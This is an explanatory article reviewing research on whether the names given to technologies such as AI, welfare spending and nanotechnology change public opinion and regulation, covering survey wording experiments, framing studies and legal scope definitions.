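# How the names given to AI technologies affect their regulation

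## What is a technology label, and how could one change a regulation?

A technology label is the common name for a technology or field of research, such as "nanotechnology", "genetically modified organism", "frontier AI" or "killer robots". It is different from a "product label", such as the tag on a jar in a shop. Scientists, campaigners, companies and civil servants all coin technology labels. A technology nearly always has a name by the time a legislature takes it up, and many people who work on policy believe that the name affects what the legislature does. In *Naming is framing*, Potter (2025) argues that language "shapes governance" and that the language problems of cybersecurity are now recurring in AI governance.

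A technology's name is distinct from its frame, although Potter's title equates them. A frame consists of the facts, values and arguments that someone chooses to present about a technology, and it may or may not include the name. A newspaper article about gene-edited wheat that opens with drought has a different frame from one that opens with corporate patents, even if both use the same name for the crop. An editor could also change the name throughout either article without changing any facts.

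Experimenters can vary either a technology's name or the information people receive about it. In a name-only test, they randomly assign people to groups and show each group the same text except for the name, so any difference beyond chance comes from the name. In an emphasis-framing experiment, the groups read different facts or arguments. If one group reads about AI as an arms race and another reads about it as a medical tool, they learn different things, so a disagreement about regulation does not show that a word changed their views. Most of the studies people cite as evidence for the power of names are emphasis-framing experiments. Researchers have since tested different names for AI too, but the best-known wording experiment concerns American social policy.

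### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

Since 1973 the General Social Survey, run by the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, has asked Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. In 1984 the survey's designers began to vary the wording at random, and from 1985 on about half the respondents heard "welfare" in the list while the other half heard "assistance to the poor". *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) reports that in 2018, 23.6% of the people who heard "welfare" thought the country spent too little on it and 38.9% thought it spent too much. Of those who heard "assistance to the poor", 73.2% answered "too little" and 7.2% "too much".

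That was a typical year. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, pooled fifteen surveys and about 29,300 interviews. The share answering "too little" was on average 43.7 points lower for "welfare", and the gap never fell below 38 points. The same experiment covered ten other areas of spending, which make a useful comparison:

| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Average difference in "too little", 1984–2004 |
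|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 points |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 points |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 points |
| Foreign aid | Assistance to other countries | less than 1 point either way |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 points |

"Solving the problems of the big cities" implies a result, which "assistance" does not, and "halting the rising crime rate" includes the claim that crime is rising. Those two pairs are close to emphasis framing. When the wordings are near-synonyms, the difference almost disappears, even for foreign aid, which ranked last among the public's priorities every year.

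Respondents probably didn't treat "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" as near-synonyms, though these terms also look similar in meaning. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, compared people's answers to each wording with their answers on other subjects. In four of six surveys, people who wanted less welfare spending were more likely to call their own taxes too high. With "the poor", the relation was reversed. Smith concluded that "welfare" also brought to mind waste and bureaucracy, and suggested that the word may draw less support because it names a program, while "the poor" names a problem.

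Later results from the survey fit this. After Congress reformed welfare in the mid-1990s, the share who thought the country spent too much on "welfare" fell from 62.4% in 1994 to 39.3% in 2000, while the share who said the same of "assistance to the poor" fell only from 15.5% to 11.5%. Smith and Son attribute part of the change to approval of the reforms, which implies that many respondents had been judging an actual program and noticed when it changed.

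A June 2024 YouGov survey came closer to testing the name alone. Half of its 1,105 respondents answered questions about "government welfare" and half answered the same questions about "government assistance", and the wording made no significant difference. Samples of that size could miss a small effect, but hardly one of forty points. YouGov did not repeat the General Social Survey's question, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of that survey's gap comes from mentioning the poor, or from the different programs people think of, and less from negative associations with the word "welfare".

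The size of the gap also depends on who answers. In 2021, *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments* put the original pair of wordings to 1,590 online participants and scored the answers from −1 ("too little") to +1 ("too much"). The word "welfare" moved the average by 0.24 to 0.29. The 2018 General Social Survey percentages, scored the same way, give a difference of about 0.8. The online sample leaned Democratic, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Within that sample, the effect was between 0.11 and 0.20 for people lowest on a scale of racial resentment and just over 0.5 for those highest. Smith had found in the 1980s that racial attitudes were about equally related to both wordings, so the explanation for the gap is still unsettled after decades of replication.

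Names for technologies raise the same difficulty. "Killer robots" and "autonomous weapons" may make people think of different machines, so someone could want to ban killer robots but only regulate autonomous weapons without being confused.

### Five routes from a name to a rule

A technology's name could affect its regulation through public opinion, attention, the law's definition of its own scope, an institution's mandate, or a group's success in claiming the name for itself. These routes work differently, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

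Surveys study how a name could affect regulation through public opinion. If a name makes voters more hostile to a technology, elected officials may regulate it more strictly. A name could also mislead officials about public opinion without changing voters' views. Smith warned in 1987 that a politician who saw only the survey question about "welfare" might decide that public assistance lacked support and could be cut with impunity, while one who saw only the question about the poor could make the opposite mistake.

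A technology has to be on the policy agenda before anyone can regulate it, and a vivid name may get it there. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas suggests that whether policymakers address an AI issue may depend on whether its framing resonates with them intuitively. But the attention may have effects that the person seeking it didn't want. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, gives the example of a campaigner who warns that superintelligence is coming and therefore needs strict regulation. People may repeat only the claim that superintelligence is coming, which may excite investors.

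A law also needs a scope definition, the clause that sets which products, systems or companies it covers. When that clause uses a label, the meaning of the label determines what the law covers. Process-based regulation of genetically modified organisms, for example, covers a plant because of how a breeder made it, whatever the finished plant is like. A label can affect regulation in this way without changing anyone's opinion.

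Names can also affect who is responsible for a problem. The US military's early talk of "cyberspace" presented the internet as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of Maas's account, this helped justify the military's role in cybersecurity. Veale and Brown (2020) write in *Cybersecurity* that the strong association of the word "cybersecurity" with national security and defense agencies has raised concern that governments will treat programs as security matters when they should not.

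The last route is to capture a term. A group attaches an established word to its own activity and gains the money, trust or legal treatment that goes with the word. Strategic polysemy makes this easier. A speaker uses a word that has both a narrow technical meaning and a broad everyday one, benefits from the associations of the everyday meaning, and retreats to the technical one when challenged. An abstract reposted in *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* calls the practice "glosslighting" and says it has helped mobilize investment in AI. Keller (2024), in *Beyond the Buzz*, writes that prominent industry figures dominated the US Senate's closed-door meetings on AI strategy in the fall of 2023, and that they have an interest in defining the terms of the discussion. Not all ambiguity is strategic, though. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that "AI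 security" can mean protecting AI systems from cyberattack or the effects of advanced AI on national security, and treats this as ordinary confusion between communities that a shared vocabulary could clear up.

### What the claim rests on

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and argues that terms affect law and policy in two senses. In the broad sense, a term brings analogies into a debate and so influences the direction of policy, even when the people using it believe it is neutral. In the narrow sense, the definitions in a statute fix what the law covers and what an agency has the authority to do, so the choice of term "may make or break the resulting legal regime". Courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may understand "frontier AI" differently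 from the experts who proposed it.

The support for this consists of earlier scholarship, legal reasoning and historical cases, with no experiments on lawmakers. The broad claim has weaker support. Maas cites a finding that AI researchers tend to prefer definitions based on what a system technically does, while policymakers tend to prefer definitions based on human-like performance. The researchers who found this suggest that defining AI by human-like performance might prime policymakers to think about future threats. But officials who already worry about future threats might choose such a definition because of that worry.

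The narrow claim is better supported, because a definition's legal effects can be traced. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a law regulates a proxy that never matched the law's purpose or no longer does. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to raise the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", which left a loophole for a Soviet system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Maas also cites US rules from the early 2010s on drones and self-driving cars whose definitions covered too much or too little. Legislators had to repeal some of these rules.

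These cases show that the wording of a definition can defeat a law, but they show less about the effect of names. The export rules for "high-performance computers" failed because of the number used to define the term, and they would have failed just as fast with a different label and the same number.

### Telling cause from coincidence

The effect of a name is hard to isolate because people choose names for a purpose. A group that wants a ban will pick an alarming name, but it will also lobby, publish and hire lawyers, so if the ban comes, the name may not be what caused it. An accident can also produce a new word and a new law in the same month without either causing the other. Finally, names that preceded a famous regulation stay in use, while alarming names that led to nothing are forgotten and nobody counts them.

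Much of the writing on AI vocabulary does not try to show that names change regulation. *Method, Mind, and Morality* states that it does not measure the causal impact of frames and offers only plausible mechanisms. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and attributes the failures of AI governance "in significant part" to the wrong vocabulary. Its leading example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, launched to the public in February 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could leave the model "confused", and it limited their length. The paper objects that this describes a statistical system as if it were a disoriented person. Yet it also concedes that limiting turns cuts off the text the model has to process, which the statistical description would recommend too. The paper argues that the two vocabularies would still lead to different monitoring and different standards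 of success. That may be so, but the word appears to have made no difference to the measure Microsoft took.

Four questions help to sort the stronger cases from the weaker ones.

1. Did the word come before the decision? A name that spread only after officials had settled on a policy cannot have caused it. This is the easiest thing to check and rules out a good deal, but plenty of words precede decisions that they had no part in.

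2. Did regulators treat the same technology differently under another name? This is the nearest that history comes to a name-only test. It works only if the two names really cover the same thing, which is where "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" run into trouble.

3. Who chose the word, and had they already chosen the policy? If the ministry that drafted a rule also coined the term, the policy probably picked the word. A word that scientists coined for their own purposes, and that lawmakers later took over, makes a better candidate for a cause.

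4. Does the rule's text depend on the word? One can replace the word with a plain description and see whether the rule still covers the same things. Words in speeches and preambles usually make no difference here. Words in a scope definition often do.

These questions can have different answers within a single case. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space before they settled on the phrase "in orbit", so the policy goal shaped the wording. Once the phrase was in the text, though, it determined what the Soviet Union could build without breaking the treaty. The word "cyberspace" may have helped the US military gain a role, but The Regulatory Review calls the choice of term strategic. If the military already wanted the role when it began to use the word, that ambition explains at least some of the effect credited to the word.

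## Do people judge AI differently when it goes by another name?

The name changes some judgments of AI but not others. When researchers changed only the name of an automated system, people's ratings of its fairness and of their trust in it changed by up to about one point on a seven-point scale, but the job the system did mattered more. Random assignment removes the doubt about motives raised by cases such as "cyberspace". However, the experiments are limited as evidence about regulation, because most measured impressions of AI and few asked whether people wanted rules for it.

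### Changing only the name

Researchers who study reactions to automated decisions describe similar systems to their participants as an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence", often with little other detail. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) examined whether the choice of word affected people's answers. They ran two tests in which only the name changed, using participants recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. More than three quarters of the participants lived in the United Kingdom.

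In one test, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence" or "computer", with no description of what the system did. They rated it on five-point scales for how tangible, complex, controllable, familiar, humanlike and competent it seemed. The term affected all six ratings, accounting for 44% of the variation in familiarity, 36% in tangibility, 18% in competence, 14% each in controllability and humanlikeness, and 11% in complexity. "Artificial intelligence" seemed the most humanlike, averaging 2.39 against 1.65 for "computer", though its average was still on the "disagree" side of the scale. It also seemed less controllable (3.52) than a "robot" (3.93) or a "computer program" (3.91). It scored 4.01 on competence, well above "sophisticated statistical model" (3.44) but no higher than "computer" (4.23).

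These differences are large, but many of them reflect what the words mean. People are right to rate a computer as more tangible than an algorithm, for example, because only the computer has a shape. The same difficulty arose with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". The ratings of controllability could matter more for regulation, since people may want stricter rules for a technology they think nobody can control. However, Langer and colleagues did not ask about rules.

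The same 397 people then judged whether the technology named on their screen would do thirteen tasks better or worse than a human. The name made no significant difference. Ratings varied by less than 0.2 points between terms on a five-point scale, but by 1.8 points between tasks, from predicting the weather (highest) to diagnosing mental illness (lowest). Langer and colleagues warn that the question may have hidden an effect of the name, because people who compare a machine with a human may lump all machines together as "not a human".

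In the other test, 622 participants read about what the system did. Langer and colleagues took two short stories about a worker called Chris from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, the system assigns Chris to check a part of a factory's machinery, using records of which parts have broken down. In the other, it evaluates his work at a call center by analyzing the content and tone of his calls. The researchers called the decision-maker either "a manager" or one of six terms for a system, and kept the rest of each story the same. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and their trust in it from 1 to 7.

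| Decision-maker | Fairness, evaluating Chris | Trust, evaluating Chris | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
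| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated Chris, people rated it lowest under the name "artificial intelligence" and highest under the name "sophisticated statistical model". The gap was about two thirds of a standard deviation for fairness and nearly one for trust, which is large for a change of one phrase. The estimates are imprecise because each group had only 40 to 48 people. The data are compatible with a true difference in fairness of about 0.4 to 1.6 points.

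The pattern did not carry over to assigning work. For that task, the names made little difference to how fair people thought the technology was, and "sophisticated statistical model" went from the best ratings to the worst. A company or campaigner therefore can't expect a name that improves people's opinion of one use of the technology to do the same for every use.

The task had a larger effect than the name. People who read about "artificial intelligence" rated it about 2.6 points fairer when it assigned work than when it evaluated Chris, and trusted it about 2.4 points more. In the evaluation story, the name "sophisticated statistical model" helped most, raising fairness and trust ratings by 1.0 and 1.1 points, but the system still scored well below the human manager. People who disliked the idea of a machine judging a worker did so under all six names, though to different degrees.

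Langer and colleagues also asked seven questions about procedural justice, such as whether Chris could appeal the decision and whether the procedure was free of bias. The names had no significant effect on the combined score. Langer and colleagues suggest that effects on single questions may have canceled out when they averaged the answers. People may also infer little from a name about whether a worker can appeal. These questions are closer than a general fairness rating to what a law on automated decisions would require, and the names affected the answers to them least.

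The names "artificial intelligence" and "automated system", the pair closest to a real choice in European law, also produced little difference in ratings. The European Commission's ethics guidelines refer to "AI", whereas the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, refers to "automated means". In the evaluation story, "automated system" scored 0.4 points higher on fairness and 0.3 higher on trust, but neither difference was significant. Groups this small could easily miss an effect of that size, so the result does not show that the two names are interchangeable.

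Even a modest effect of wording can change a study's conclusion. Lee had found no significant difference in how much people trusted an algorithm and a human manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when the system was called a "robot" or a "computer program", but people trusted it significantly less than the manager under the other four terms, including Lee's "algorithm". An official who relied on one survey could therefore misread public opinion, as Smith warned in the case of "welfare".

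Langer and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why the name mattered more for evaluating a worker than for assigning him a task. An unwelcome use of a machine may surprise people, so they look harder at whatever information they have, and in these stories they had little besides the name. If so, names would matter most for the uses that legislators argue about. But it also implies that names would matter less once people learn how a system works and how often it makes mistakes, which a legislative debate might tell them. The experiment can't settle this because it covered only two tasks, with one short story for each.

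Two other studies suggest that familiarity partly explains why people judge some names more favorably. *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, Burns and colleagues, 2020) measured people's feelings about 25 common technology terms. Respondents saw familiar technologies as better and advanced ones as less good. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* (Ragot, Martin and Michaud–Redon, 2020) collected words related to AI from 705 people, then tested how the words affected anxiety about AI in another 552. People had a more positive view of "computers" than of "robots" or "new technologies". The paper is a one-page abstract and gives no effect sizes. It states that anxiety influences the regulation of AI, but the experiment measured only anxiety, not its effect on regulation.

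If familiarity does drive these results, the older findings may not apply to the public today. In the tests Langer and colleagues published in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, "artificial intelligence" scored just under the midpoint for familiarity. Many more people have since used something called AI, and they may judge the name by that experience.

### Rewriting the whole description

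Some critics worry less about the technology's name than about the human qualities people attribute to it. In 2022 Emily Tucker, executive director of the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, said she would stop using the words "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", partly because the public might assume the technology is more capable than it is. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested a version of that concern on 954 people, most of them in South Africa and the United Kingdom.

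Inie and colleagues invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two tutoring apps, and wrote two short pitches for each product. One pitch used humanlike language, in which a system might "know", "decide" or have "neurons", and the other avoided it. For each pair, participants read a humanlike pitch for one product and a plain pitch for the other, then chose the product they would trust more. The study did not strictly test names alone, because whole phrases changed, but the researchers tried to keep each product the same across its two pitches.

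Participants picked the product with the humanlike description in 51.0% of 4,985 choices about which they would trust for their own use, and in 50.9% of 4,968 choices about which would give its users better results. Neither share differed significantly from half. Participants did favor the humanlike descriptions for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and the plain ones for drones, but the preference about drones disappeared when Inie and colleagues repeated the study with a different type of humanlike language. With so many comparisons, a few would probably be significant by chance. Participants explained their choices more by the product than by the wording, such as one who would trust AI to transport goods more than people.

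The comments also showed an effect of naming that does not show in the totals. A plain pitch for an email assistant called Cameron replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". One participant who chose it wrote that, with personal data, they would trust it "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal tool because it "doesn't use neural networks", although the description had only omitted any mention of them. Both participants had views about AI but did not realize that the product was meant to be AI. The name affected which products they applied their views to, without changing the views. Similarly, the label in a law's scope definition affects which products the law applies to.

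Reading more humanlike language did not have much effect either. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave US participants seven or eight pages of published articles about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems. In the humanlike version, participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". In the other, they read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The analysis covered 815 people.

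Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". Unlike the methods used in most studies that find no effect, Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is absent. The researchers concluded that humanlike language had little or no immediate effect on these opinions. They also gave 97 of the participants articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Those articles shifted opinions substantially, so the questions could register a change.

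The plain versions sometimes also changed who was described as acting. Where the humanlike text described "smart engines" influencing what people buy, the plain text described companies using algorithms to do so. That change might well have led readers to blame the companies more, but it made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that years of exposure to humanlike language could have an effect that a single sitting does not.

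### Changing the facts, and asking about policy

The name-only tests by Langer and colleagues and by Ragot and colleagues didn't measure support for regulation. The experiments that measured views on policy used emphasis framing, so they can't isolate the effect of a name.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested whether adding as little as one sentence to a definition of AI changed people's support for it. In March 2020, they gave the same definition to 1,936 people in a nationally representative US survey. Some then read a "social progress" sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying that it "could spell the end of humanity", and others read both or neither. Participants then gave their views on developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning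 AI altogether. The researchers combined these answers into a scale of support from 0 to 4.

Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one, a difference the researchers calculated as 0.17 standard deviations. Neither group differed significantly from the people who read no extra sentence, who averaged 2.50. Even people who had just read that AI might end humanity slightly supported it on average. Images widened the gap somewhat, with support ranging from 2.70 for the hopeful sentence with pictures of Alexa and Siri to 2.22 for the frightening one with pictures of film villains such as the Terminator.

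The gap in trust between "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model" was more than five times as large as the gap Bingaman and colleagues found. This doesn't show that names have a stronger effect than arguments, because the studies differ in several ways. Langer and colleagues compared the most and least trusted of six names, in small groups, for an unpopular use of a system that participants knew almost nothing about. Bingaman and colleagues asked about AI in general, on which people may already have had an opinion. They also note that a single sentence is a weak treatment, and that research on nanotechnology suggests stronger effects when a message mentions risks or benefits to the individual.

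The scale includes one drastic policy, a ban, but the researchers report only the combined score. Their results therefore don't show whether the frightening sentence made anyone more likely to want AI banned or just less willing to fund it.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) measured support for regulation separately, in a preregistered experiment with a representative US sample of 2,142 people. Some read that AI can save energy, for example in buildings. Others read that training and running AI uses a lot of electricity and causes carbon emissions. A control group read nothing. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist, but the source made almost no difference. The answer scale ran from −100 to 100.

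| Outcome | Control average | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |

The texts changed people's beliefs about AI's environmental effects, but raised support for regulation only about a fifth as much. That 5.4-point increase is also statistically fragile. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. A two-sided test would have put the p-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Support was already fairly high in the control group, which may be one reason a single text added little.

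Support for subsidies was more responsive, rising by 15.4 points for AI-enabled heating and cooling after the positive text. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this was because the text praised the kind of technology the subsidy would pay for, whereas the negative text discussed AI more broadly. If they are right, a message affects support for a policy more when it addresses the same subject as the policy, and a vivid general warning about AI may have little effect on support for a particular bill.

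The experiment also produced a result that may be due to the label "AI" itself. The text about energy-saving buildings made people more willing to pay for a premium chatbot subscription, although a chatbot has nothing to do with heating a building. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group very different technologies together because all of them are called AI. People could then approve of or distrust a technology undeservedly because it shares a name with another. Testing this would require describing the same heating system to another group as "automatic climate control" and checking whether they also became more willing to pay for the chatbot. The published experiment had no such group.

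The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises advocacy groups on communication, kept the name "AI" but varied its definition in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). A pilot with 250 people tested five definitions, all describing AI as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data. Afterwards, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. Three survey experiments followed, with 7,867 US adults in total. The surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so they too come from the period around ChatGPT's release.

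According to the FrameWorks Institute, defining AI as a process for finding patterns led people to reject the ideas that it is always accurate and that it is developing consciousness. Persuading them that AI can be biased took a longer explanation of where the data come from. In interviews, people who had feared that AI would take over seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness. FrameWorks counts this as correcting a misconception, but someone who thinks an AI system could escape human control without being conscious would call it false comfort. A definition that makes people more open to rules against bias might also make them less interested in rules against loss of control.

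FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends a longer definition, which adds that AI uses the patterns it finds to "make predictions or support decisions". None of the five definitions in the pilot included that clause, and one stated that AI cannot make predictions as humans can. The evidence for the pattern-finding part may therefore not apply to the new wording.

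In its surveys, FrameWorks also asked the most specific regulatory questions of any experiment described here, including questions about independent audits of training data, federal approval of data before companies train on it, and a US Department of Artificial Intelligence. The published graphs, however, cover only beliefs, such as whether AI is unbiased or needs humans to function, which changed by roughly 2 to 7 percent relative to people who read nothing. FrameWorks reports no effect on support for the policies. The clearest measured increase in support for regulating AI is therefore the 5.4 points that facts about electricity produced in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment.

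The ten terms that Langer and colleagues tested do not include "frontier AI", "superintelligence" or "AI safety", so their results provide little evidence about the labels that lawmakers now argue over. To test such labels, researchers could ask two groups about the same bill, calling its subject "frontier AI" for one group and "large AI models" for the other.

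## How far do framing effects carry from a survey into policy?

A survey experiment usually records a person's opinion minutes after they have read a single message. By the time a legislature votes, that person may have heard the other side and forgotten most of the message. They will also have judged both sides by values they already held. All of this can weaken an effect that looked strong in the survey, or reverse it for some people. Even if a change in public opinion lasts, lawmakers still have to notice it and act on it.

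Researchers have studied the early part of this process closely for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, because few people had opinions about it yet. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports that 53% of Americans surveyed in December 2006 had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology and another 28% had heard just a little. The emphasis-framing experiments in this research kept the name "nanotechnology" and varied the information around it. They can't show what would have happened under another name, but they do show what can happen to an opinion after the first message.

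### Hearing one side, then both

*Framing Effects on Public Opinion about Nanotechnology* (Cobb, 2005) reports an experiment within a national survey of Americans. The frames changed people's emotions and opinions consistently, but not by much. Messages about specific risks or benefits had more influence than messages about the general merits of science, and benefits were only somewhat less persuasive than risks.

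Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison varied the definition of nanotechnology instead. One group read a definition based on its applications, another read one based on its risks and benefits, and a third read one that covered all three. According to *Language matters* (2011), a summary of the results, support was 0.77 points higher after the applications definition than after the risks-and-benefits one, and 0.84 points higher than after the comprehensive one. The summary does not give the length of the scale, so it is hard to tell how large these differences are. But the two definitions that mentioned risks produced almost the same level of support, and the only one that left them out produced more.

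Mitchell (2013) reports in *Small differences in how a technology is defined can make a big difference* that people who read the applications definition of nanotechnology were less motivated to learn more about it. The choice of definition made no difference to the attitudes of people with a college degree in science. If the same is true of the scientists who advise legislators and regulators, a flattering definition will have less effect on them than on the public.

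The applications definition is an example of one-sided framing. In most legislative fights, people would hear opposing messages, which is called competitive framing. *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (Druckman and Bolsen, 2009) draws on Druckman's earlier work with Dennis Chong, which found that opposing frames often cancel out unless one is inherently more compelling.

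To see whether facts would break such a tie, Druckman and Bolsen ran an experiment on Election Day in 2008. Student pollsters at polling places in northern Cook County, Illinois, offered every third voter $5 to fill in a questionnaire, and 621 people took part. The voters read short descriptions of genetically modified foods and of carbon nanotubes, tiny graphite structures that can help turn sunlight into electricity. Some read only the descriptions, while others also read an argument for or against the technology, a factual statement for or against it, or a combination. The argument for nanotubes was about energy costs, and the factual statement for them was that they would double the efficiency of solar cells. The voters then rated their support for each technology from 1 to 7.

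Every one-sided message moved opinion in the expected direction. Reading only an argument about the health risks of nanotubes lowered support by 15.5% relative to the control group, and reading only a fact about them lowered it by 18.8%. The difference between the two was not significant. The control group averaged 4.82, so support fell by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points. But when people read an argument on one side and a fact on the other, their support did not differ significantly from the control group's. This was true for both technologies, whichever side had the fact.

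Facts changed opinions about as much as arguments did, but they were no better at countering an argument on the other side. Each group had only about 70 people, so a small advantage for one side could have gone unnoticed. The control group's description was also not entirely neutral, because it presented nanotubes as an efficient alternative to coal, oil and gas. Still, an effect of most of a point on a seven-point scale became too small to detect once people read one opposing sentence. A label that tests well on its own could lose its advantage just as quickly when opponents respond.

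### The same information, opposite reactions

An average opinion can stay the same while individual opinions move in opposite directions. Braman and colleagues compared about 1,500 people who read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology with about 350 who also read a paragraph on its benefits and another on its risks. The benefits included stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and the risks included invisible monitoring devices and harm from breathing in tiny particles. Participants then judged whether the benefits or the risks would be greater, on a four-point scale where higher scores favored the benefits.

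The researchers also measured people's values. Individualists want to leave more to individuals and markets, while communitarians put more weight on collective interests. Hierarchs are more comfortable with differences in rank than egalitarians are.

| Group | Definition only | With balanced information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
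| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

Individualists and communitarians hardly differed before reading the balanced text, but afterwards individualists were more favorable. Braman and colleagues call this strong confirmation that people interpret information about risk to fit their values, but the shifts are small. The two groups that differed most, hierarchical individualists and hierarchical communitarians, ended up only 0.34 points apart. The researchers also used one-sided significance tests, and dividing 350 readers into four cultural types leaves few people in each.

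The evidence against the opposite theory, that people come to like nanotechnology as they learn about it, is more convincing. Earlier polls had suggested this because the people who already knew about nanotechnology were the most positive. In this survey too, 81% of those familiar with it thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, which knowing about nanotechnology can't explain. More likely, some people are both relaxed about risk and inclined to read about new technology. The balanced information also did not make people who were new to the subject more favorable on average.

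*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes two further experiments. In one, everyone read the same balanced information, but the researchers drew attention to different uses of nanotechnology. When they stressed consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit and egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. When they stressed monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. The team hoped that a message about companies selling products to clean up the environment would appeal to everyone, but it didn't. Messages about protecting people from biological weapons or arsenic in groundwater made nanotechnology seem more dangerous overall, perhaps because anxiety about those threats spread to it.

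In the other experiment, participants read arguments from fictional experts and tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. People might respond to a technology's name in the same way, since they often learn it from a campaigner or company they already trust or distrust. If so, a test of the name alone could show no average effect because one group responded favorably and another unfavorably. A test that omits who is using the name could also miss much of what happens in a real debate.

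### What people remember

Few experiments on new technologies test the same people again later. Druckman and Bolsen cite one by Lulu Rodriguez, who gave people information about food irradiation and measured their attitudes three months later. By then the effect had largely disappeared. If a bill takes a year to pass, a single memorable article at the start may have little direct influence on what voters think at the end.

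An early message could still matter indirectly, by creating an opinion that affects how people interpret later evidence. Ten days after the election, Druckman and Bolsen sent their participants new studies of both technologies and asked them to rate each study's effectiveness from 1 to 7. The 206 people who replied based their ratings partly on whether they agreed with the studies. The researchers estimated that someone who had strongly opposed nanotubes would give the unfavorable study 4.50 and the favorable one 3.54, while someone who had strongly supported them would give the unfavorable study 2.65 and the favorable one 5.04.

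These ratings show the influence of earlier opinions, but they don't isolate the influence of the frames, because values and background knowledge also shaped those opinions. Participants also knew a second survey was coming, which may have encouraged them to form firmer views. Even so, their opinions were not very firm. A one-point difference in support for nanotubes on Election Day predicted a difference of only 0.37 points ten days later, compared with 0.64 for the more familiar genetically modified foods. Reading the new studies may have changed some minds, and ordinary inconsistency in people's answers would also lower both figures.

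In most framing experiments, researchers also choose what participants read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let participants choose their own information about health care policy over time. Opinions formed in response to the first frame persisted instead of fading as they usually do, and people rejected later frames. Among people who follow a technology out of interest, opinions shaped by an early frame may therefore be harder to change than the typical experiment implies.

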